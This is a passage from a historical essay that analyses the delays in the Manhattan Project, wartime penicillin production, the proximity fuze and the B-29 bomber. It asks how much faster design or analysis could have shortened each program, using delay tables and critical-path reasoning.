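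The danger is that the trials show the plant to be wrong. Suppose the builders begin after the first design, and the redesign in month 22 makes everything they have built useless. They lose the money spent on nine months of construction, but if they can start again at once, the program still finishes in month 52, the same as if they had waited.

A program might not be able to start again immediately after a first attempt, because that attempt could have used up steel or skilled workers that money cannot replace. Kelley and Walker describe a project whose schedule called for 27 mechanics when only eight were available. Limiting the work to eight would have lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. The Manhattan Project had priority for such resources, and its director, General Leslie Groves, began building production plants based on what he called "the most meager laboratory data".

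Trying several approaches at once buys time in a different way. When a program needs all of its tasks, it has to wait for the slowest path. When any one of several approaches would do, it has to wait only for the first to succeed. Scherer sets out an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40 percent chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design needs another 50 months and $100 million. The expected results, including Scherer's own alternative of building prototypes one after another, are:

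| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected months |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46.5 |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 65.7 |

In Nelson's comparison, building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one, because the second reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad design. If each month saved is worth $1 million, building three is better still. Scherer objects that Nelson compared only programs that build all their prototypes at the same time. Building them one after another and stopping at the first good one costs the least but takes the longest, so finishing sooner still costs more.

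If AI could tell from the drawings of two fighters whether either was good, the air force would need to build only one prototype. That would save $10 million, but the expected time would still be 50.8 months, the same as if it built both. AI would save time over building both only if it could sort through more designs than anyone could afford to build. With enough designs, it would almost always find a good one, and the expected time would approach 40 months. Those 40 months include building the prototype and developing it further, which make up most of the physical work.

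Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends parallel approaches mainly when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb met the first two conditions but not the third. In May 1942 there were five candidate methods for producing the material for a bomb, and Scherer puts the expected cost of each at about $100 million. James Conant argued against dropping any of them yet. He wrote to Vannevar Bush that one method might take six months or a year longer than another, and that by discarding some now "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He was right that the methods were hard to judge, since their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Spinning uranium in centrifuges was among the favorites in December 1941, but the project cancelled it less than a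 year later.

Pursuing several approaches in parallel let the Manhattan Project combine methods and switch to a backup when its first choice failed. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes the project until mid-1944 as a race between competing methods that reached a dead end. None of the uranium methods was enriching the metal enough, and the simpler of two bomb designs turned out not to work with plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier passed over, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. By the spring of 1945 the uranium was passing through three plants in turn. Oppenheimer also moved most of his laboratory onto implosion, the harder bomb design, which a small group had been studying as a backup.

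Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route. They could be combined because every plant produced uranium with more of the 235 isotope in it, so one plant's output could feed the next. The plants mostly existed already when the idea came up, and somebody could have thought of it sooner.

In hindsight, pursuing both the uranium and the plutonium routes saved very little time. The New Mexico test used plutonium and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium, so if the project had pursued only one route and kept to the same dates, the first explosion would have come at most three weeks later. The second route was mainly insurance, which the project had good reason to want in the summer of 1944, when both routes were in trouble.

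## The atomic bomb, delay by delay

Roosevelt approved the detailed production plans on 28 December 1942, eleven months into the 43-month bomb project. Scientists had spent most of that year working out which methods of making fissile material were worth building factories for. The next 31 months, up to the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, went mainly to building those factories, getting them to run, and designing weapons for the material they produced.

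The uranium and plutonium routes could each have led to a bomb without the other, so each had its own critical path. A late uranium plant could have delayed the uranium bomb used on Hiroshima, but not the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico.

Long waits for permission mostly ended when Groves took charge in September 1942. Gosling records that the Army had put off buying the Tennessee site pending further study, and that Groves moved to acquire it within two days of his appointment. The next month he gave the physicists in Chicago a week to settle on a reactor design, telling them even a wrong decision was better than none. To save time, the project also mostly skipped pilot plants, the small trial versions that engineers normally build first. Faults that a pilot plant would have revealed turned up in the full-sized factories instead.

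### The magnets at Oak Ridge

The electromagnetic plant, code-named Y-12, sent beams of uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. The equipment stood in large ovals called racetracks, each with 96 vacuum tanks set between magnets. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors to have the first racetrack running by 1 July, although the tank design was still changing. They broke ground on 18 February but did not agree on the final design until 17 March.

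The builders soon needed blueprints faster than the engineers could draw them. Designers working ten times as fast would have ended that wait, but the plant was also short of electronic tubes, generators and regulators. Gosling considers those shortages the most serious threat to the July date. A shortage of copper for the magnets was quicker to solve, because the Army could borrow almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury instead.

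Trial runs of the first racetrack went badly from October 1943. Tanks leaked, and the magnets pushed them out of line. Welds failed, circuits malfunctioned and operators made mistakes. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves arrived on 15 December, shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to their manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers. A second racetrack started in mid-January and also kept breaking down. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

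Little of this involved new physics. Engineers could have calculated the force of the magnets on the tanks. Power companies had run oil-cooled transformers for decades, so somebody with time to check every part might have thought to keep dirt out of the oil. The designers didn't have that time because the builders were already waiting for their drawings. Much faster designers would have had time to check, and would probably have caught some of these faults on paper. They would have been less likely to prevent bad welds and operators' mistakes, and once the coils had failed, repairing them took workshop time rather than design time.

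Starting the plant four months late did not necessarily delay the bomb by four months. A plant whose output keeps rising loses little by missing its first, least productive months. If the early racetracks would have made a tenth as much uranium-235 per month as all of Oak Ridge was making by the end, Oak Ridge could have made the four months' lost output in 0.4 of a month at its final rate, or about twelve days. The delay would be closer to four months if every later racetrack also started late, and some later delay is likely because crews and engineers learned on the first ones.

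Underestimating how much material a bomb needed may have caused a longer delay than the coils did. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12, at least five months after work had begun on the original plant.

Some of that error came from calculation. At Berkeley in 1942, two physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, had found a more exact equation for how neutrons spread through the material, and a team with desk calculators had worked through it. The answer was up to six times some previous estimates, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of wartime computing at Los Alamos. Better mathematics could therefore change the project's estimate of how large a factory it needed. But Gosling describes the experimental results of 1942 as inconsistent, and calculation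 could not have settled which of them were right. Groves suspected that the 1943 figure would later come down again.

### A plant without its barrier

The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, depended on a porous barrier that nobody could yet make well enough. The process pumps a uranium gas against the barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, and repeats this many times. By the end of 1941 scientists had shown with a single small unit that the principle worked, according to the Smyth Report chapter reproduced as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. A barrier for a factory also had to survive a heavy, corrosive gas under pressure and be possible to make in bulk.

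In January 1943 an interior decorator, Edward Norris, and a chemist, Edward Adler, had a nickel mesh barrier for gaseous diffusion that looked promising, and Groves authorized full production. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Decatur, IL* describes what followed. On 1 April the Houdaille-Hershey Corporation, a maker of car shock absorbers, began building a factory for the barrier in Decatur, Illinois. By that fall Kellex, the company responsible for K-25, had a different barrier, which combined the Norris-Adler method with another that used compressed nickel powder. Kellex wanted to strip the unfinished factory and convert it to make the new barrier. Harold Urey, a scientist at Columbia University, warned that abandoning the older barrier would keep gaseous diffusion from producing enough uranium-235 for a bomb. In January 1944 Groves chose the new barrier, and workers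 stripped and re-equipped the factory.

The change wasted up to nine months of work at Decatur, but probably delayed K-25 by less than that. Contractors had started on K-25's main buildings only in September 1943, and finishing and equipping them would have taken a long time whichever barrier was used. K-25 was going through its last leak tests in the winter of 1944–45, and by March 1945 its operators had solved most of its problems.

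Urey's warning was never properly tested. In late summer 1943, before the dispute came to a head, the project had reduced K-25's job to enriching uranium part of the way, leaving Y-12 to finish. That made the barrier less of a bottleneck for the bomb, although Y-12 then needed retooling to take the new feed. K-25 did run, and in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Percival Keith's Interview*, recorded in 1965, the former head of Kellex credits its completion partly to another change, from flat barriers to tubes, though he was defending his own company's choices.

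A very fast designer could have used theory to calculate how much separation an ideal barrier would give, but probably not to predict how a particular nickel sheet would corrode or clog, so he would still have needed to make and test samples. The experts of the time were poor at predicting the result. By mid-1944, less than a year before K-25 was working, even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it and wanted Groves to expand Y-12 instead.

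But the barrier that Kellex proposed combined two existing methods, and somebody could have had that idea earlier in 1943. If they had had it before April, Decatur would not have needed its first set of machinery. Developing the barrier took a series of test cycles, so a better idea could have saved the most time, and spending less time between tests could have saved a smaller amount.

### Building the Hanford reactor

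In November 1942 DuPont's managers told Groves that mass production of plutonium could begin by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. Their date turned out to be about right.

The first big design question was how to cool the reactor. Water was convenient, but it absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and nobody knew whether the reactor could spare them. DuPont preferred helium. The first experimental reactor began its chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi's work with it showed that more neutrons were available than anyone had expected, and in late February 1943 DuPont switched to water. A fast enough design team could have drawn up both versions in advance, but it would still have needed Fermi's measurement to know which to build, and shortages of uranium and graphite had delayed his reactor.

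Preparing the site took another six months. An Army officer, Franklin Matthias, arrived in February to buy half a million acres, and many landowners went to court over the price. The project recruited laborers from all over the country, but many left because of the conditions. Work began on the first reactor's water plant on 27 August 1943 and on the reactor itself in February 1944. Builders finished the reactor's base and shield by mid-May, spent a month stacking graphite and fitting the top shield, and needed two more months for wiring and pipes.

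Late drawings held up some of the work at Hanford. In the summer of 1943 DuPont lacked both workers and final blueprints for the chemical plants that would extract the plutonium, so it stopped work on them and concentrated on the reactor. By the end of the year it had dug two large holes for the plants. But it finished two of them by December 1944, in time for the first uranium from the reactor, so the interruption probably did not delay the bomb.

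The uranium fuel needed airtight aluminum cans to keep the cooling water off it. The Aluminum Company of America was the only firm still working on a way to seal them, and in 1943 many of its cans failed their vacuum tests because of bad welds. Gosling compares the cans to K-25's barrier, another part that could stop a whole plant. In mid-1944 there were still too few to fill a reactor, yet Fermi loaded the first one on 13 September, so the shortage delayed the work by a few weeks at most. Thinking faster would have helped little, because welders had to learn by spoiling cans and each can had to be tested.

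### Xenon

The reactor started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran for about three hours at a higher power than any earlier reactor. Then its power began to fall, and by the evening of the next day the reaction had stopped. The following morning the reactor started again, and its power climbed to the same level and fell once more.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits. It absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor produced them. After each shutdown the xenon decayed, which let the reaction restart. DuPont's engineers had fitted the reactor with many extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the company was too cautious. Filling those tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

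Three months passed between start-up and that first fuel, but the xenon cannot account for all of that time, because fuel has to spend time in a working reactor before it contains useful plutonium. Without the spare tubes, the delay would have been much longer. Radiation would have made it very hard to rebuild the core of a reactor that had already run, and building a replacement at the same pace would have taken about seven months from the start of work on the reactor itself.

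A faster physicist could have listed the fission products and asked whether any might absorb enough neutrons to matter. But physicists of the time had to measure how strongly each one absorbed neutrons, and the effect was clear only at high power. DuPont did not know about xenon either. It had left room for something to go wrong, though the people who understood the physics better saw no need for it. A designer who trusted his calculations more might have left the tubes out, so faster analysis without that measurement could have made this delay worse.

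### The plutonium that ruled out the gun

While Hanford was under construction, Los Alamos was designing a weapon that would use plutonium, of which very little existed. One cyclotron produced 28 micrograms, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021). The laboratory favored a gun, which brings two pieces of material together, over implosion, which compresses a single piece. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the New Mexico test, explains that the gun looked simpler to engineer and much more certain to work.

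The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up extra neutrons and partly turn into plutonium-240, which could set the bomb off too early. Only plutonium from a reactor could show how bad this would be. X-10, a small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, started up on 4 November 1943, and Morgan dates its first sample at Los Alamos to April 1944. The physicist Emilio Segrè found that the sample's atoms split spontaneously five times as often as expected, which *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) calls "a shocking discovery". Two plutonium guns had passed their field tests the month before, but the project gave up on them on 17 July.

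Fast thinkers could have taken Seaborg's warning further, but they could not have worked out the size of the problem without measurements of how readily plutonium captures another neutron and how often plutonium-240 splits by itself. The existing measurements were not always good. The same article quotes the physicist Robert Wilson, who called the state of some of the basic fission data "a disgrace".

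The warning could have justified more work on implosion as insurance. Physicists had discussed a forerunner of implosion at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, but at Los Alamos Seth Neddermeyer tested the idea with little support. The mathematician John von Neumann visited in the fall of 1943 and argued that implosion would work better at higher speeds and need less material, after which the laboratory took it more seriously. It made implosion the main effort only after Segrè's results, about nine months later. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been possible in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky. Teller's inclusion is debatable, since Lewis says the hydrogen bomb soon distracted him and he was replaced as head of the implosion theory group. But von Neumann's visit is a good example of one person's idea advancing a program by months.

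The experimental X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge probably saved more time than any amount of analysis could have. When Groves moved the production reactors to Hanford, Washington, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, saw no reason to build any reactor at Oak Ridge. DuPont insisted on one to learn from. Without it, the first reactor-made plutonium at Los Alamos would have come from Hanford on 2 February 1945, ten months after the X-10 sample arrived.

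The failure of the plutonium gun wasted more than a year of work but may have hardly delayed the program, since the gun would have been useless until there was enough plutonium for it. According to *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021), there would be enough for an implosion bomb in mid-1945, and by von Neumann's argument a gun would have needed more. The main effect was that the weapon designers, who had been well ahead of the factories, lost their slack and had about a year to make a much harder design work.

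### Calculation and trials

In the reorganization of July 1944, Oppenheimer set up one division to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and another to work on explosives. The theorists had too little plutonium to test their ideas directly, so they relied heavily on calculation.

At first, about a dozen people, many of them wives of the scientists, did the calculations by hand with desk machines. By October 1943 they were falling behind on the gun design, and the laboratory decided to order punched-card machines from IBM. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, dates their delivery to 4 April 1944, so the theorists waited about six months for hardware that would let them think faster. In the meantime they rehearsed the method by giving each person one operation and passing the results along on index cards. When the machines came, the physicist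 Richard Feynman raced the human team against them, and the team kept pace for two days before tiring.

Lewis writes that the first implosion problem took three months, but according to Archer it was finished in May, which would mean it took less than two. The group had completed only eight problems by the end of 1944. Later a problem took about three weeks, and the group finished twelve between April and July 1945.

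Better multiplying machines had arrived in late 1944, but much of the speedup came from the operators. Most were Army recruits, and for security reasons nobody had told them what they were calculating. After Feynman got permission to explain, they found ways to run two or three problems at once on cards of different colors, so that fewer machines stood idle. Secrecy had been slowing the work, and lifting it for about twenty people required no new equipment.

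Archer thinks this probably happened in March 1945, the month the project approved the implosion design. If he is right, the fast calculations came too late to influence that choice. The slow ones had already helped rule out the version the laboratory favored until late 1944, and had supported an alternative that the physicist Robert Christy proposed that September. Six months passed between Christy's proposal and the approval, and faster calculation could have saved some of that time. ENIAC, an electronic computer, could do in 30 seconds what took a person 20 hours, but its builders did not finish it until the end of 1945.

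Besides calculations, the designers were waiting for test results, workers and supplies. Neddermeyer had found it hard to make his early test implosions symmetrical, and in his August 1944 timetable Groves promised implosion weapons only if the experiments went well. Each test needed workshops to make the charges and people to fire them. Los Alamos was short of physicists and machinists that fall, and its purchasing system, designed to protect secrecy, delayed supplies. James Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every civilian machinist he could find.

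### What set the date of the test

The first plutonium bomb needed a finished design and enough plutonium. The supply of plutonium can account for the whole period from Roosevelt's approval to the test:

| Step | Dates | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the type of reactor | 28 December 1942 to late February 1943 | 2 | Measurement and design |
| Preparing to build | Late February to 27 August 1943 | 6 | Drawings, land, housing, recruiting |
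| Building and loading the reactor | 27 August 1943 to 27 September 1944 | 13 | Construction |
| Start-up to first irradiated fuel | 27 September to 25 December 1944 | 3 | Xenon, production |
| Storage and chemical separation | 25 December 1944 to 2 February 1945 | 1 | Production |
| Waiting for plutonium in quantity | 2 February to May 1945 | 3 | Production |
| Shaping, assembly and test | May to 16 July 1945 | 2½ | Production, testing |

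Project leaders approved the weapon's design about two months before plutonium began arriving in quantity, which suggests that producing the plutonium took longer than designing the weapon. But the margin was narrow, since explosives work continued after March and the metallurgists had their methods ready only just before the metal came. The test took place twelve days after its original date, 4 July. Saving a month at Hanford alone might have brought the test forward by only a week or two, because unfinished work on the weapon would then have held it up.

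If all the thinking had been instant, the delays in the first two rows would have shrunk the most. Removing them completely would move the test to about November 1944, but the real saving would have been smaller, because part of those eight months went on buying land, building a camp and finding workers. Implosion would also have had to be ready by the earlier date. The first reactor-made sample reached Los Alamos in April 1944, which would have left seven months to develop and test implosion. The real effort took a year, starting that July. Faster calculation would have closed some of that gap, but it would not have shortened the time spent making and firing explosives.

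The laboratory froze the uranium bomb's design in February 1945 and was confident enough in it to skip a full test. From then until August, the project was mainly waiting for uranium-235, and it expected to have enough for only one bomb by that summer. Better weapon design could not have shortened that wait, but better design of the enrichment plants two years earlier might have.

### Two bombs in three weeks

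Ord finds it striking that two such different routes produced their first bombs within three days of each other, counting from Hiroshima to Nagasaki. He thinks this was probably because the project kept to a strict timetable and was willing to spend whatever it took to meet it. Measured from the New Mexico test to Hiroshima, the gap was three weeks, which is still very short.

Groves's behavior supports Ord's explanation. In August 1944 he promised the Army's chief of staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and it was dropped five days after that date. Whenever one part of the program fell behind, he put more resources into it. He doubled Y-12, added a thermal diffusion plant to feed it, and backed the transfer of scientists to Los Alamos when implosion was in trouble.

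But scheduling had limits, and the two bombs were ready close together partly by luck. If DuPont had left out the spare tubes, no timetable would have achieved that. Groves had hoped for implosion weapons by the end of June 1945 and did not get them. When he wanted still more uranium, he proposed another diffusion plant and another set of racetracks, which could not be ready before February 1946. By the last winter of the war, spending more money could no longer make the uranium bomb ready much sooner.

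To the extent that Ord is right, the delays cannot be added up. Managers who keep moving people and money to whichever of two routes is behind will tend to finish both at about the same time. If Y-12 had worked at once, Groves might have eased off on K-25 or sent engineers elsewhere, and the bomb would have come sooner by less time than Y-12 lost. The months in the table below therefore overlap, and show how long each delay lasted, not how much earlier the bomb would have come without it. The last column gives the confidence in each delay's class and its place on the critical path.

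| Delay | Months | Class | On the critical path? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 planned too small | 5 or more | Understanding, limited by poor data | Probably, for the uranium bomb | Low |
| Y-12 coils and other faults | 4 | Design, then repair | Partly, for the uranium bomb | Medium |
| K-25 barrier and the Decatur refit | Up to 9 | Testing, with one late idea | Partly, for the uranium bomb | Low |
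| Waiting for uranium-235 after the design was frozen | 5 to 6 | Production time | Yes, for the uranium bomb | High |
| Choosing the reactor's coolant | 2 | Understanding, waiting for a measurement | Yes, for the plutonium bomb | Medium |
| Preparing to build at Hanford | 6 | Design and construction mixed | Yes, for the plutonium bomb | Low |
| Building the first Hanford reactor | 13 | Construction | Yes, for the plutonium bomb | High |
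| Sealing the reactor fuel | Under 1 | Tooling and testing | Possibly, for the plutonium bomb | Low |
| Xenon in the reactor | Under 3 | Understanding, limited by missing data | Yes, for the plutonium bomb | Medium |
| Low priority for implosion | About 9 | Understanding and decision | Nearly, for the plutonium bomb | Medium |
| Slow implosion calculations | Up to 6 | Understanding | Nearly, for the plutonium bomb | Low |
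| Waiting for plutonium in quantity | 3 | Production time | Yes, for the plutonium bomb | High |

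## Penicillin, the proximity fuze and the B-29 bomber

After Roosevelt approved the production plans, the atomic bomb program spent most of its remaining time building plants and waiting for their output. The other three novel programs lost time while researchers looked for a mold that would make penicillin in a tank, engineers kept firing fuzes until enough of them worked, and mechanics rebuilt B-29s that had already left the factory.

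### Penicillin and the search for a better mold

Howard Florey, the head of the Oxford team, and his colleague Norman Heatley reached the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941. Their American contacts had sent them there because it had a fermentation division, according to the American Chemical Society. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* records that work began the next day, but the building was over 80 degrees Fahrenheit, its new air conditioning would not run until September, and the Oxford spores failed to grow. HistoryNet, a popular history site, dates the first tiny batch of mold to the end of July.

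Andrew Moyer, the laboratory's expert on feeding molds, suggested adding corn steep liquor, a nitrogen-rich syrup left over from milling corn. The USDA Agricultural Research Service reports that he and Heatley had raised the yield tenfold by 26 November. A culture takes about a week to grow, so in the seventeen weeks after the first batch they could have run about seventeen rounds of trials, however quickly they interpreted the results, though each round could include many flasks. A better chemist would have saved time mainly by guessing the right mixture in fewer rounds. Moyer's guess depended partly on where he worked, because corn steep liquor was familiar to agricultural researchers but obscure to most others. An equally good chemist elsewhere might not have thought of it.

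Even with a richer broth, production was hard to scale up. The mold grew as a thin film on the surface, and the first wartime run required 10,000 gallons of broth, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. At a quarter of a liter per bottle, that would fill about 150,000 bottles. Firms that used surface growth needed thousands of flasks or milk bottles every day, MIT Technology Review notes. In a tank, the mold grows throughout the liquid, so one vessel can replace thousands of bottles if air reaches the mold. The Peoria team pumped air into deep vats of corn steep liquor and got faster growth and more penicillin than with the surface method.

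The Oxford strain had yielded only traces of penicillin when submerged, so the laboratory also needed a different mold. It collected samples from around the world, and the best one came from a cantaloupe found in a Peoria market in 1943. Nobody could have deduced which mold would be best, because biologists did not know which genes controlled penicillin production and could not tell a good mold from a poor one by looking at it. They had to grow each candidate and measure how much penicillin it made.

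The length of a search like this depends on how rare good molds are and how many samples the laboratory can test. If one mold in a thousand is good enough and the laboratory can test fifty a week, the search takes about twenty weeks on average. Twice as many technicians would cut that to ten. Faster thinking would hardly shorten the search, though a cleverer researcher might find a quicker test or a better place to look.

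It is hard to say how much the cantaloupe strain contributed to the penicillin supply for D-Day, because firms were already switching to fermentation tanks when it appeared. Pfizer bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn in the autumn of 1943 and converted it into a tank plant in about five months. By June 1944, manufacturers had made 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings.

Some of the time before that looks like a decision delay. Four companies had agreed to help in December 1941. The National WWII Museum's *Penicillin fact sheet* (2017) names them as Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. According to HistoryNet, the War Production Board began to pay for major research only after a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston in November 1942, when penicillin worked well on burned survivors. Hesitation accounts for at most part of those eleven months, because Oxford had made only enough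 of the drug to treat six patients. Officials therefore had little evidence to go on, and doctors could not produce more evidence without more penicillin.

### Making penicillin without the mold

While researchers in Peoria searched for molds, British and American chemists tried to build the penicillin molecule from simpler chemicals. Success would have made the molds and the fermentation tanks unnecessary, but the effort supplied no penicillin for the war. Swann (2009), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, observes that almost all histories of the drug neglect this work. Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, explains that difficulty in working out the molecule's beta-lactam ring greatly hampered the chemists, and that nobody completed a synthesis until 1957.

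The beta-lactam ring is a square of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. So small a ring is strained and breaks easily, and the ordinary methods of organic chemistry tended to destroy it. Two members of the Oxford team, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, proposed the ring in 1943. Other leading chemists preferred a different structure, and they could not settle the argument with chemical evidence.

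Dorothy Hodgkin, also at Oxford, settled the structure of penicillin in 1945 with X-ray crystallography, which works out where the atoms are from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The method required a lot of arithmetic, which faster calculation would have shortened. It also required crystals of pure penicillin, which came only from the mold, so the chemists who hoped to replace fermentation had to wait for it to supply the material.

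Better chemists might have accepted the right structure two years earlier, since two of their colleagues had already proposed it. They would still have needed a way to close the ring. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in the 1950s, using a carbodiimide, a reagent mild enough to leave the rest of the molecule intact. Chemists had known of carbodiimides since the nineteenth century but had not thought of using one for this purpose. Someone with much better ideas could conceivably have synthesized penicillin during the war, but I wouldn't call it likely.

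 Even then somebody would have had to turn a delicate laboratory procedure into a factory process, and manufacturers still make penicillin by fermentation today.

The failed effort to synthesize penicillin did not directly delay the supply, which came from mold. It may have delayed the supply indirectly, because firms had a reason not to spend money on fermentation tanks if they expected chemists to succeed soon.

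The delays below overlap, so they do not add up to the program's 30 months.

| Delay | Months | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a better growth medium | 4½ | Testing, shortened by one good idea | Medium |
| Finding a strain that did well in tanks | Up to 24 | Testing | Low |
| Waiting for large-scale government backing | Up to 11 | Decision, with little evidence available | Low |
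| Converting the first large tank plant | 5 | Construction | Medium |
| Building up output before D-Day | 3 | Production time | High |
| Failing to synthesize the drug | None directly | Understanding, limited by missing crystals and methods | Medium |

Penicillin's largest delay thus came from searching among living organisms, whose behavior nobody could yet predict.

### The proximity fuze and the gun

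The fuze's designers understood their device much better than Peoria's biologists understood mold, but they had difficulty making it survive being fired from a gun. Firing a shell subjects everything inside it to about 20,000 times the force of gravity, so a one-gram part presses on its mount like a 20-kilogram weight. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the shell also spins at 500 revolutions per second, and the space for the fuze is about the size of a pint milk bottle.

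The basic circuit came early. In September 1940, a month after the project began, a British mission arrived in Washington and described British work on proximity fuzes, which EarlyRadioHistory.us calls unsatisfactory. The American team, led by the physicist Merle Tuve, was also considering fuzes triggered by light or sound, but by the spring of 1941 it had chosen a radio fuze based on the British circuit. Most of the remaining work was making that circuit survive being fired, and then producing it in quantity.

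Radio tubes were the most obvious weakness, since they were made of thin wires inside glass. Tuve put five companies to work on tougher ones between 1940 and 1942. All five designs survived being fired from a gun and went into working fuzes, but some were far easier to manufacture than others. According to Tuve's 1944 summary, reproduced by Johns Hopkins APL, one company spent two years and large sums on pilot lines and never got beyond laboratory quantities. Another reached 4,000 tubes a day, a third could not exceed 20,000, and a fourth was making 260,000. The fifth made two million tubes of such uneven quality that the program set them aside.

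A fuze needed at least four tubes, so 20,000 tubes a day would have supplied at most 5,000 fuzes, an eighth of the daily output at the end of 1944. Tuve concluded that "some design factors unpredictably limit production", though perhaps a better production engineer could have predicted more of them. Tuve dealt with this by paying for several designs at once, which protected the program against choosing the wrong one.

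Early fuzes used dry batteries, which deteriorated in storage. Engineers later developed a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired. The shock and spin that wrecked other components activated it. The shock broke a glass capsule of liquid inside the battery, and the spin spread the liquid between the plates.

### Firing, failing and firing again

The team tested its fuzes by firing them in shells. They fired some straight up so that the shells would land nearby and engineers could recover them. They fired others over water, where the fuze was supposed to detect radio waves reflected from the surface as the shell came down. After each failure, the engineers reworked the glass, the filaments, the wiring or the wax.

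By January 1942, four months after a complete fuze first worked, the success rate was 52 percent, and the Navy ordered the fuze into production. Allard, a naval historian, puts the first production contract at $85 million. A fuze that burst near its target half the time was a large improvement on the alternative, which burst after a preset time and required gunners to predict exactly when the shell would reach a moving aircraft.

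Ordering early let the factories prepare while the trials continued. Reflections from water were a poor substitute for an aircraft, so in April 1942 the team hung a full-sized aircraft target from a balloon, and later fired at aircraft shapes made of chicken wire. Carnegie Science dates the final trials, against radio-controlled drones over Chesapeake Bay, to August 1942. The Navy provided three drones for the series, and the cruiser *Cleveland* destroyed all three on the first day with four bursts.

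Testing continued after production started. The Navy flew a tenth of each day's 500 fuzes to its proving ground in Virginia for test firing. At that rate, the first shipment of 5,000 shells took about eleven days to accumulate, and in that time the proving ground could fire about 550.

The team allowed no more than one shell in a million to burst at the gun's muzzle, a rate too low for any practical number of test firings to confirm. So the engineers relied partly on testing the safety switch by itself. Mercury inside the switch kept the fuze from detonating until the shell's spin drove the mercury through a porous wall. Inspectors spun samples from each day's production, timed the mercury's passage through the wall, handled the switches roughly and then X-rayed them.

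It is hard to say how much of the 29 months faster thinkers would have saved. They could have shortened only the redesign in each test cycle, and the team kept running short of space and machine tools. Better thinkers might have needed fewer rounds, though Tuve believed success depended on many details that only trials could reveal. For example, they could not have predicted from the physics of radio whether a particular wax would crack.

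The last three months involved little invention. The shells had to travel from California to the South Pacific, where crews learned to use them while targets were few. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber, using five of the new shells by Carnegie Science's count. HistoryNet describes this as the first time anyone had deliberately brought down an enemy aircraft with a near miss. Allied commanders held the fuze back from the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six more months, partly because they expected the Germans to be better than the Japanese at detecting and jamming it.

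| Delay | Months | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing radio over light and sound | About 8, overlapping with tube development | Understanding and testing | Low |
| Reaching the first complete fuze that worked | 13 | Testing, with redesign between trials | Medium |
| Raising the success rate to 52 percent | 4 | Testing, with redesign between trials | Medium |
| Trials on realistic targets and preparing factories | 9 | Testing and tooling | Medium |
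| Shipping, training and waiting for a target | 3 | Physical, but unrelated to the design | High |
| Holding the fuze back from Europe | 6, after first use | Decision | High |

The fuze is the clearest example of delay through repeated trials. No single failure set the work back by much, but there were many, and engineers had to test-fire each new design from a gun.

### Ordering the B-29 before it flew

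The B-29 was first delayed in August 1938, when the War Department turned down an Air Corps request to develop a pressurized bomber with a range of 4,000 miles and limited experiments for the next two budget years to aircraft that supported ground troops. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, valuable time was lost. Roosevelt's new interest in air power had removed many of the obstacles by the end of 1938, but General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, did not get permission to develop what became the B-29 until 2 December 1939, sixteen months after the refusal.

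Arnold estimated that normal procedures would not produce the B-29 before 1945. The Army therefore took a risk by ordering the bomber early, when it had only blueprints and a wooden mock-up. When the first prototype flew in September 1942, the Army had 1,664 of the bombers on order, according to one volume of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Another volume gives 1,644.

The early order mattered mostly because of the factories. Boeing broke ground for a B-29 plant in Wichita, Kansas, in June 1941 and finished it eighteen months later, according to *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012), by the retired Air Force colonel Walter Boyne in Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the Army had waited for the bomber's first flight, the same eighteen months of construction would have ended in March 1944 instead of December 1942.

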